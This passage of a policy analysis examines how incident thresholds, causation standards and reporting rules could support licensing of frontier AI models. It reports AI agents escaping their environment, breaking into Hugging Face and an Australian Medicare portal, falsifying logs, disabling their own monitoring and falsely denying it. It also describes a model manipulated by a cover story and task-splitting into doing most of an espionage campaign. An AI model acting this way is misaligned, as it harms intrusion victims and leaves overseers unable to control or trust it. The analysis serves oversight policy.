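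The larger problem is that a trigger based on change does not limit the level of harm a company starts from. A product that harmed users at a steady rate would never set it off. Slow growth could also go undetected. If the rate rose by 5% a month and the regulator compared each month only with the previous one, no month would look unusual, but after a year the rate would be about 80% higher. It would be safer to compare each result with the level at licensing and to set an absolute ceiling as well. Setting the ceiling would require a political judgment about how much harm is acceptable, which better statistics would not settle.

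### Which DORA measures would suit a frontier model?

If a regulator copied DORA's thresholds unchanged, almost any fault in a popular chatbot would count as a major incident. Figures cited by Gomez and colleagues imply that ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users, so the threshold of 100,000 users would be about 0.014% of them. Because people use the product throughout the EU, most faults would also meet the threshold for geographical spread. If the regulator classed the chatbot as a critical service, a two-minute formatting error could qualify as a major incident.

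Percentages have a different weakness, because even a trivial fault can affect every user. One *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines*, on the EBA's 2020 proposals, observed that if online banking fails for one second, probably 100% of users are affected. An AI rule should count only people who suffered a defined harm or were exposed to a serious risk of one, not those who merely noticed a fault.

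Downtime would be a misleading measure because switching off a frontier model may be the right response to an incident, whereas DORA treats an interrupted service as the problem. A developer that took its model offline for three hours to contain an escape would cross a downtime threshold by acting responsibly. It would make more sense to measure how long a safeguard was off, or how long an agent kept acting outside its permitted environment after the first alert. OpenAI's agents kept using their message board for a week after the June 27 alert, which would have stood out on such a measure well before they reached Hugging Face.

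DORA's measure of cost includes only the firm's own losses. That may be adequate for a bank, which often has to compensate its customers, but much of the damage from an AI incident may fall on people who have no contract with the developer. An AI version would have to include their losses too.

DORA's special rule on intrusions is worth copying with two changes. The rule covers attacks on the firm, but an AI regulator would also need to cover attacks by the firm's own models. The regulator would have to drop the word "malicious", because an agent may break into a server to pass a test rather than to cause harm.

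DORA's requirement that an incident affect critical services would also work well for AI licenses if the license listed the developer's critical safeguards. An incident that affected none of those safeguards would normally stay below the threshold, even if it inconvenienced many users. Harm like that from the Grok images would qualify if the list included the filters on image generation.

### How could a developer game the score?

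DORA already closes some obvious loopholes. Downtime lasts until the service is back to its previous level, even if the firm partly restores it sooner. A firm must also count its losses before subtracting any money it recovers, such as insurance payouts.

Timing is less well protected against abuse. If a firm has not classified an incident as major within 24 hours but does so later, it still has four hours from that decision to send its first notice. Firms need this flexibility because the facts may change, but a dishonest firm could use it to delay the decision. The older payment guidelines were stricter, at least on paper. Luxembourg's financial regulator told payment companies to classify an incident within 24 hours of detecting it (CSSF, 2021). An AI rule could let developers revise their classification later but start the deadline when they knew the relevant facts.

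A developer could also manipulate a percentage by adding users who are unlikely to show distress. If it added its chatbot to a phone keyboard and 300 million people began using it to correct their spelling, the share of users showing signs of distress would fall sharply, even though nobody would be better off. The regulator could prevent this by tracking the same product and type of use over time.

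A developer might also describe two failures as having different causes so that they would not be counted together, or estimate its costs at €95,000. Inspectors could catch some of this by comparing the reports with internal repair records. If engineers closed both incidents with the same software fix, the developer would find it hard to argue that the causes were unrelated.

Measurements of continuing harm would be the easiest to distort, because the developer controls the model and the data. The developer could stop looking for signs of distress, or train the model to steer conversations away from the words its detection software recognizes. The license would have to require the measurement and specify the method, and outside researchers would need to check samples of conversations, using detection software the developer had not seen.

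Even a well-designed score would leave some incidents just below the cutoff. The regulator would still need its power to open a review for other stated reasons, for example, when a developer meets one threshold and narrowly misses three others.

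## How can harm be attributed to a frontier model?

Regardless of how a regulator scores an incident, it must also establish that the licensed model contributed to the harm. This is often difficult because a model is rarely the only cause and the developer usually holds most of the records.

### What does it mean for a model to cause harm?

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. At least four standards could connect the chatbot to the death:

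- But-for cause: the patient would have lived if the criminal had not had the chatbot.
- Material contribution: the chatbot's help was more than trivial, even if the attack might have succeeded without it.
- Indirect cause: the chatbot led to the death through someone else's actions, here the criminal's. This describes the route from the model to the harm, so a law can combine it with a strict or a lenient test of how much the model mattered.
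- Added risk: the chatbot made the death more likely than it would have been with the tools criminals already had.

These standards can give different answers on the same evidence. Suppose attacks like this succeed 10% of the time with ordinary tools and 15% of the time with the chatbot. About 10 of every 15 successful attacks with the chatbot would then have succeeded anyway, so the chance that it made the difference in any one of them is:

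*(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 1/3*

A civil court normally requires proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. On this evidence alone, the family could prove but-for cause only if the chatbot had more than doubled the attacks' success rate. A regulator should still worry about a product that makes attacks on hospitals succeed 50% more often.

### Which standards do the laws use?

SB 53 uses material contribution as its test but does not define it. A court might borrow from California's standard jury instruction on causation, under which a "substantial factor" must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York has since adopted California's definition.

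SB 53 also has an exclusion based on added risk. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a catastrophic risk does not include risk from information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form", unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot that would have given the same answer. The exclusion does not cover a model's own actions, such as hacking. It is unclear how it applies to a model that combines fifty scattered papers into one plan and corrects the user's mistakes. The plan is probably not "substantially similar" to the papers, even though every fact in it may be public.

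Another exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion adds little, but it does make clear that a developer remains responsible if the model contributed materially, even when an attacker also used other programs.

The EU AI Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" does not specify how strong the link between an incident and the harm must be. Under Article 73, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a but-for test, under which the incident must have been necessary for the harm "in its concrete form". This wording prevents a developer from arguing that a criminal who attacked one hospital with a model's help would have attacked another a month later without it.

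The draft also accepts a link if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to have occurred otherwise. It treats the two phrases as equivalent, but a one-in-three chance might count as reasonably likely without being more probable than the alternative. The draft covers only high-risk systems, so for frontier models it is at most an indication of how the Commission thinks.

### Misuse by a person: the 2025 espionage campaign

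Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

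Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote as text, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

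Outsiders could not check the estimate because the report gives no server addresses, file fingerprints or sample logs, an omission that security researchers criticized. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had put the rate at thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company also acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to validate its results. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its estimate would leave out any hours the operators spent checking results elsewhere and any work they did with another company's model.

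Even a 40% share would have been a material contribution, so the exact figure matters less than the dispute over it makes it seem. For the same reason, SB 53's exclusion for combined software would not have helped Anthropic, even though the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

The human approvals might matter more. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final decision on which data to take. SB 53, which was not yet in force, covers a model's cyberattack only if there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A few minutes of human approval could therefore put a campaign outside that provision, even if the model did most of the work.

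The state-backed group probably could have broken in without Claude, though more slowly and against fewer targets. Reviewers could leave that uncertainty unresolved, but they would need to find out how long the accounts operated before Anthropic noticed, why the cover story worked on Claude, and whether the regulator had granted the license on the assumption that such a story would fail. Anthropic held nearly all the evidence on these points.

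### Harm to a user: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

The written record is unusually detailed. Fortune (2025) reported that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the full chat history shows it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before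 he used the chatbot. All of these figures could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in another.

OpenAI argues that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. It has given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. Even complete transcripts cannot show what Raine would have done without ChatGPT.

In a filing quoted by Radio Royal, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". That argument would be weaker under the Commission's draft reading, which includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that some distressed teenagers will confide in a chatbot even if its terms of use forbid it.

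No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused the death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT cases proposed for coordination, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, reports in its *Case Update* that a San Francisco court will handle them together. Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 lawsuits before him by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties dispute whether ChatGPT is a service or a product, which would bring stricter liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

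OpenAI has released several newer models in the fifteen months since the Raines sued. If a license review had to wait for a verdict, it would examine a model few people still used. In the first week, a regulator could ask the narrower question of what was supposed to happen when OpenAI's systems identified a message about self-harm, and whether it did happen.

### A model acting on its own: four days in July

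From July 16 to July 20, 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held about half of the evidence about the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had records of the attack but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI had records of its agents' commands, reasoning and messages, but did not connect them to the breach until it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

A stolen credential is good evidence because it is unique and the victim can confirm it. The style of an attack usually suggests only the kind of attacker. If OpenAI had not kept the agents' files, the two companies might have needed much longer to make the connection.

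After that, but-for cause was fairly clear. No outsider had directed the agents, so the breach would not have happened without them. It was harder to tell what each of the two models had done, because the agents worked together and some falsified their records. That uncertainty would matter a great deal if each model had its own license, but little if OpenAI held a single license as a company.

A licensing authority could have shortened the search by sending technical traces of the attack to every licensed developer on July 16 and requiring each to check its records within a day. The authority would not have needed evidence against a particular company, because the request would not be an accusation.

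### Why a review may need less proof than a lawsuit

A damages claim compensates for a past harm, so the plaintiff must prove that the defendant is legally responsible for it. That responsibility can depend on duties that reveal little about a model's safety. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if a court accepted both arguments, a regulator might still want to know how ChatGPT's safeguards handled the gunman's conversations.

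The cost of a mistake is also different. The civil standard of more than 50% treats wrongly awarding damages and wrongly refusing them as about equally bad. Suppose a license review costs $5 million in everyone's time, and finding a broken safeguard would prevent $50 million in harm. The review is worth opening whenever:

*probability that the safeguard is broken > 5 ÷ 50 = 10%*

These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator might reasonably open a review on evidence too weak to win a court case. Revoking a license harms a developer far more than a review does, so a regulator should need much stronger evidence to revoke one.

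### Grading the evidence

US drug manufacturers must report a serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days, whether or not they believe their drug caused it. The same rule would not work for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because many of them will die or fall ill each week for unrelated reasons. An AI version would need some sign that the chatbot was involved, such as relevant conversations shortly before the harm.

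Assessors then grade the evidence. The scale that the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two further categories for cases that lack information. Assessors consider whether the timing fits, whether a disease or another drug could explain the reaction, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the reaction returned when the patient took it again.

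The Naranjo scale of 1981 turns similar questions into points. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug scores 2, and improvement after stopping adds 1. Another plausible cause subtracts 1, for a total of 2, or "possible". Ruling out other causes adds 2 instead, for a total of 5, or "probable". The points are somewhat arbitrary, but assessors have to show which answer changed the result.

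AI investigators can do something roughly equivalent to giving the patient the drug again. They can restore the same version of a model, give it the same inputs many times, and count how often it behaves the same way. Repeating the espionage tasks with other models would help measure the risk that Claude added. In a case like Raine's, a rerun could show how often the model gives a dangerous reply, but not how a person would respond to it.

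A regulator could use grades like these, adapted to AI:

| Grade | Example | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | The user first contacted the model after the harm | Keep the report and close the case |
| Possible | The model gave relevant help, but so did other sources | Ask the developer for its records |
| Probable | Records show that the model helped, and other explanations are weak | Open a review if a safeguard may have failed |
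| Certain | Records and repeated reruns both show that the model did it | The same, with a stronger basis for new conditions |
| Not assessable | Essential records are missing | Find out why they are missing |

The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a different approach. It names an accident's probable cause and contributing factors without dividing the blame into percentages. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in damages suits, which helps keep the investigation separate from decisions about who pays.

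A fatal Uber crash shows why a license should not depend on an incident's main cause alone. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers only as contributing factors, though these mattered most for Uber's permission to test. Arizona's governor suspended that permission eight days after the crash, about 20 months before the board announced its findings.

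### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it privately. The developer then has no logs of what users do. If a criminal used such a model, investigators might find it on a seized computer, but otherwise they may have little evidence that it was used. They would also have to work out whether the original model was dangerous or someone had made it so by training it further.

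SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment because doing so makes a model available for use, modification or copying. But a small company that modifies someone else's open model would probably not count as a frontier developer under the Act unless it used the required computing power itself. The original developer may therefore be the only company a regulator can question.

That seems fair if the modification was foreseeable and easy. Suppose the developer obtained its license by showing that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and outside testers then remove the refusals in an afternoon. Their demonstration would justify a review better than a difficult attempt to trace one crime to one download. The review could not recall the copies, but it could change the conditions for the next release.

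### Products built on several models

A company may use one developer's model to plan a task, another's to write the code and a third's to check it. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, none of which sees all of them. Sidhu and colleagues also note that investigators may not be able to trace what happened using existing memory systems for AI agents.

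Reruns can help here too, though the results may be hard to interpret. Suppose investigators repeat an incident 100 times and the harm occurs 30 times. When they replace the planning model, it occurs twice, and when they replace the coding model instead, it occurs three times. Each replacement prevents at least 90% of the harm, so the two models' shares add up to far more than 100%. The regulator should not expect to divide responsibility neatly between the developers, and it might have good reason to review both.

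Attributing harm to a model requires the product to record which model and version produced each step. A license could require developers to attach an identifier to every output that a business customer receives, and to make those customers keep the identifier.

### Missing logs

A full record includes more than the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues divide the necessary evidence into technical context, such as an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and organizational context, such as design decisions, safeguards and who approved what. The organizational records would have mattered in OpenAI's case, because no one could tell from the agents' logs alone why staff let the run continue.

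The EU duty to tell the authorities before altering a system applies to patching the model and, under the Commission's draft guidance, to modifying log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools. For models that can alter records themselves, a license should also require a copy of the logs stored where the model cannot reach it.

Keeping all chat logs would put privacy at risk, since they contain some of the most private things people write. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the company objected on privacy grounds. Some business customers also pay for services that store no conversations. A regulator could therefore require developers to keep records of internal tests and conversations flagged by safety systems for a long time, and allow much shorter periods for other records.

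If a developer lacks records that its license required, that should itself be a reason for a review. But if the developer deleted them lawfully under a privacy rule that the regulator had accepted, their absence should not count against it.

### Could unproven claims reopen a license?

The obvious objection to a low standard of proof is that anyone could threaten a license by making an accusation. A rival, an activist or a plaintiff seeking a settlement might file a complaint to start a review. Developers of popular products would be especially exposed, because some of their users will suffer harm unrelated to the product. If each of the coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI triggered a separate review, the company would face 33 reviews before a court had decided any of the claims.

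A review can gather evidence that the person making the claim lacks. The developer may be the only one who knows what its monitoring detected or whether anyone responded. If the regulator needed proof before it could ask for those records, it would often learn nothing. Outside claims are also too useful to ignore. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yan and colleagues that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

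That reply is right about evidence, but by the same reasoning almost any accusation could justify a search for proof. A short preliminary inquiry would solve most of this problem. On a credible claim, the regulator would order the developer to preserve and hand over specific records within, say, ten days. It would open a license review only if those records, or their unexplained absence, gave it reason to think the model was involved and a safeguard supporting the license might have failed. One inquiry could cover several claims about the same safeguard.

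In a case like Raine's, the transcripts would quickly show that the model was involved. The regulator would then need to find out what OpenAI's systems did after identifying the messages about self-harm, which it could do without deciding whether ChatGPT caused his death.

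## How should an incident report be tied to enforcement?

A preliminary inquiry can start only after someone has alerted the regulator. If no victim or journalist knows about an incident, the developer has to report it, and its managers will think about how the report might harm them. They may never write it if the company could lose its license as a result, but reporting protects nobody if it can have no consequences. The bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026 vary widely between these extremes.

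### Reports that governments may not use

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers that report incidents close to the maximum legal protection. In civil, criminal and administrative cases, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it or demand a copy. The same protection would cover material the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

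There are three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The government may use it to check whether the developer obeyed the reporting rules, and to enforce them. The penalty for breaking those rules could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.
- The developer stays liable for the incident itself if someone can establish that liability with information obtained independently of the report.

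The third exception is wider than it may look, because a developer's logs, alerts and internal messages exist whether or not it files a report. Investigators could still use them if they had another way to get them. But the bill does not address whether investigators may use a report to find other evidence. If an agency learned from a report that an agent escaped on June 26 and then demanded that day's logs, the developer could argue that the demand was a forbidden use of the report.

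The first exception lets agencies use the information but gives them no new power to act on it. The commerce secretary could issue subpoenas and require corrective action, but only to enforce the reporting duty. Nothing in the bill would let the secretary halt a model or order a developer to repair a safeguard.

It is unclear whether a license review would count as preventing a risk or as regulation. A review meant to stop a second escape looks like prevention, but any new license conditions that result look like regulation. A licensing law would have to settle this explicitly, or the first developer under review would take the question to court.

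The bill's wording closely follows the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which also restricts the use of reports for regulation. The restriction makes more sense in that law, because a hospital that reports a ransomware attack is usually the victim of a crime, and the government mainly wants to warn other hospitals. But a frontier developer whose agent breaks into another company's servers is the source of the danger, and the government may need to change what that developer does.

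### Powers to stop a model

Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, after the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

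If Congress passed both bills, a report filed under one could presumably support a shutdown order under the other, because the order would prevent a risk to public safety. The government could then use a report to justify the most drastic step available, but perhaps not a milder one, such as requiring better monitoring before the next test.

The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July has no general bar on using incident reports in enforcement. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue over violations of the bill's transparency and reporting rules.

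Its strongest tool is the emergency order, which the commerce secretary could use to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing one, the secretary must give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can extend it by up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each extension.

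The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary then has 30 days to decide. If the developer waited until the tenth day and the secretary took all 30, about five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

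The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. As in SB 53, a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. On a literal reading, then, the secretary would have to show only that the risk exists now, not that the harm is close. A developer would contest that reading. On either reading, an incident that revealed a serious but smaller danger would not justify an order. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for this: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events."

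### Who could lose a license under the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act also includes something like a license. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it would have to renew every year. But the statement only registers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the government could not withdraw it over an incident. Operating without one would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that by definition has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

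The largest developers would have to hire an outside assessor, a licensed "independent verification organization", to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Only these assessors would hold real licenses. An assessor would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure in a report, had recommended adequate repairs, and could show that the developer had not made them.

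Under this rule, an assessor protects its license by reporting a problem, so it has a reason to look for problems and write them down. The rule would also work well for AI developers. A license could give credit to a developer that found a weakness, reported it and began an adequate repair before anyone exploited it.

The bill would also let the government order a new assessment of one of the largest developers after a critical safety incident. The assessor would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. This reassessment is the part of the bill most like a license review. The developer would then have to state what it will do about the recommendations. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting them, although later regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances.

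Representative Trahan's November revisions would add corrective orders, which would let the government require a repair while the model stayed in use. This could fill much of the gap between receiving a report and stopping a model. But the orders would add little to the emergency powers if the government first had to show an imminent catastrophic risk. A better test would be whether the developer had failed to maintain a safeguard it had promised.

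Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators inside the companies would sometimes see an incident before anyone had decided whether to report it, so a regulator would rely less on developers to disclose incidents. But most measures other than emergency orders would start only after 18 months, so the government might at first have to choose between halting a model and doing little.

| Proposal | Main power after an incident | Highest penalty per day | Status in early December 2026 |
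|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Use the report to respond to a risk; no power to halt a model | $2 million | Introduced in the House in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order emergency action, including a shutdown | $20 million | Introduced in the House in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a model; order a new assessment; corrective orders added in November | $10 million for breaking an emergency order; $1 million for failing to report | Introduced in July; revisions announced in November |
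| SAFE AI Act | Order a halt | Not settled | Discussion draft |

None of these proposals has become law. As of September, LegiScan recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. Kelley reported that Representative Subramanyam had pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Committees approved eleven other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

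### What aviation protects, and whom

Aviation regulators have dealt with the same conflict for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

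The Federal Aviation Administration, which issues pilots' licenses and can suspend them, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

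Reporting also gives a pilot limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of the following are true:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
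- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also may not use the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. The rule therefore covers leads taken from a report, which Moran's bill leaves open. Reports about accidents and crimes, the events that matter most, get no such protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

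EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed events within 72 hours. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and they generally may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because someone reported it. These protections don't cover willful misconduct. They also don't cover a severe disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional care, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously endangers aviation. National criminal law can also limit the protections.

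But the EU regulation lets authorities use reports to maintain or improve safety. If an authority learns from a report that an airline has a dangerous maintenance practice, it can make the airline change it without punishing the mechanic who reported it. Moran's bill allows something similar only if requiring the change counts as responding to a risk rather than regulating.

Both systems mainly protect individuals, but an AI license would belong to a company. A closer American parallel is the FAA's voluntary disclosure program for airlines and other certificate holders. The FAA forgoes a fine if the company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix.

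Southwest Airlines abused this arrangement in 2007. In March it disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes. It told the FAA that the violation had stopped, but it kept flying the planes for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor let it. Some of the planes turned out to have cracks. After two FAA inspectors raised the matter with Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. A regulator that gives credit for a report has to check that the developer has stopped the conduct it reported.

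### Does protection lead to more reports?

Danish air traffic controllers used to report few incidents because they feared punishment and hostile press coverage. A 2001 law gave them immunity and confidentiality if they reported within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003).

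A 65-fold increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but immunity may not explain all of it. The same law made it an offense not to report, and the air traffic service worked hard to explain the system and give feedback on reports. We can't tell from the totals how many reports each change produced. Many of the new reports may also have covered minor events that controllers had never thought worth writing down.

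More reports can also mean more incidents. Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed this to better reporting, including a new program that let controllers report mistakes without being punished. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that errors caught by automatic equipment at the centers handling high-altitude traffic had also risen, by 39%, which a greater willingness to report could not explain. An AI regulator would need a similar independent count, such as one from its own inspections of logs, before it attributed a rise in reports to better reporting.

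Environmental law provides better evidence about companies. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that disclosed violations with others that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the law gave them immunity for disclosed violations. They were also more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them.

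These studies cannot establish how much immunity a frontier developer should get. Researchers see only the violations that are reported, so they rarely know what share of all violations companies disclose. Facilities in places with immunity may also differ from facilities elsewhere in other ways. A pilot typically reports a personal mistake that lasted a few minutes, while an AI developer might have to report a design flaw that would cost a billion dollars in delayed releases to fix, and immunity from a fine would do little to offset that cost.

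The evidence fairly strongly favors combining protection with enforcement over choosing one. The Danish law combined immunity with a penalty for not reporting, and Short and Toffel found that both immunity and inspections encouraged disclosure. Moran's bill also includes immunity and a penalty for not reporting, but it depends on someone discovering that a report is missing.

### What happened in 2026 without licenses

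No developer held a license in 2026, so no developer risked losing one by reporting an incident. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No law appears to have required it to publish them, and its competitors could use them against it. But outsiders first made the German wiki and RubyGems episodes public.

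In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A regulator would first have to establish when OpenAI had enough evidence to recognize the breach. If the company found it only in September, the main failing was poor monitoring. If staff knew in June, the main failing was concealment, or at least a serious failure to pass information on. These failings call for different remedies, and the regulator could not tell which one occurred from the three-month delay alone.

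The American bills would not necessarily have helped Australia. Both Moran's bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the developer report to the US Commerce Department, but neither requires it to tell the owner of the system that its agent entered. Ordinary data breach laws generally require the organization that holds the data to notify others, but that organization may not know about the intrusion. An AI license should require the developer to tell the victim as well as the regulator. This would also make concealment harder, because the victim could ask the regulator what the developer had reported.

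OpenAI's later disclosures are some evidence that companies report more than outsiders could find anyway. On October 20 it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Outsiders would probably never have discovered this. But the company was under unusually close scrutiny by then, so the disclosure shows little about what it would report under less scrutiny.

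Some of that scrutiny came from investigators using general laws. The California attorney general opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, even though the state's emergency agency had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. The attorney general can compare OpenAI's conduct with its published safety framework, but has no license to review and no regular inspections to draw on.

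The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began a separate inquiry in the summer. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought the inquiry might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

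The subpoenas let the FTC obtain incident records without a reporting law. But its power concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so a deception case would depend heavily on what the company had told the public. A developer that describes its safeguards in detail gives the FTC more statements to check than one that publishes almost nothing. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on these practices. It usually obtains an order that governs the company's future conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order works somewhat like license conditions, but it comes only after a long investigation of one company.

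### How large must the penalty for silence be?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the basic economics. A purely self-interested company reports a violation if reporting costs less than it expects to pay for staying silent. With a license review, the condition is roughly:

*cost of a review < chance of discovery × (cost of a review + penalty for concealment)*

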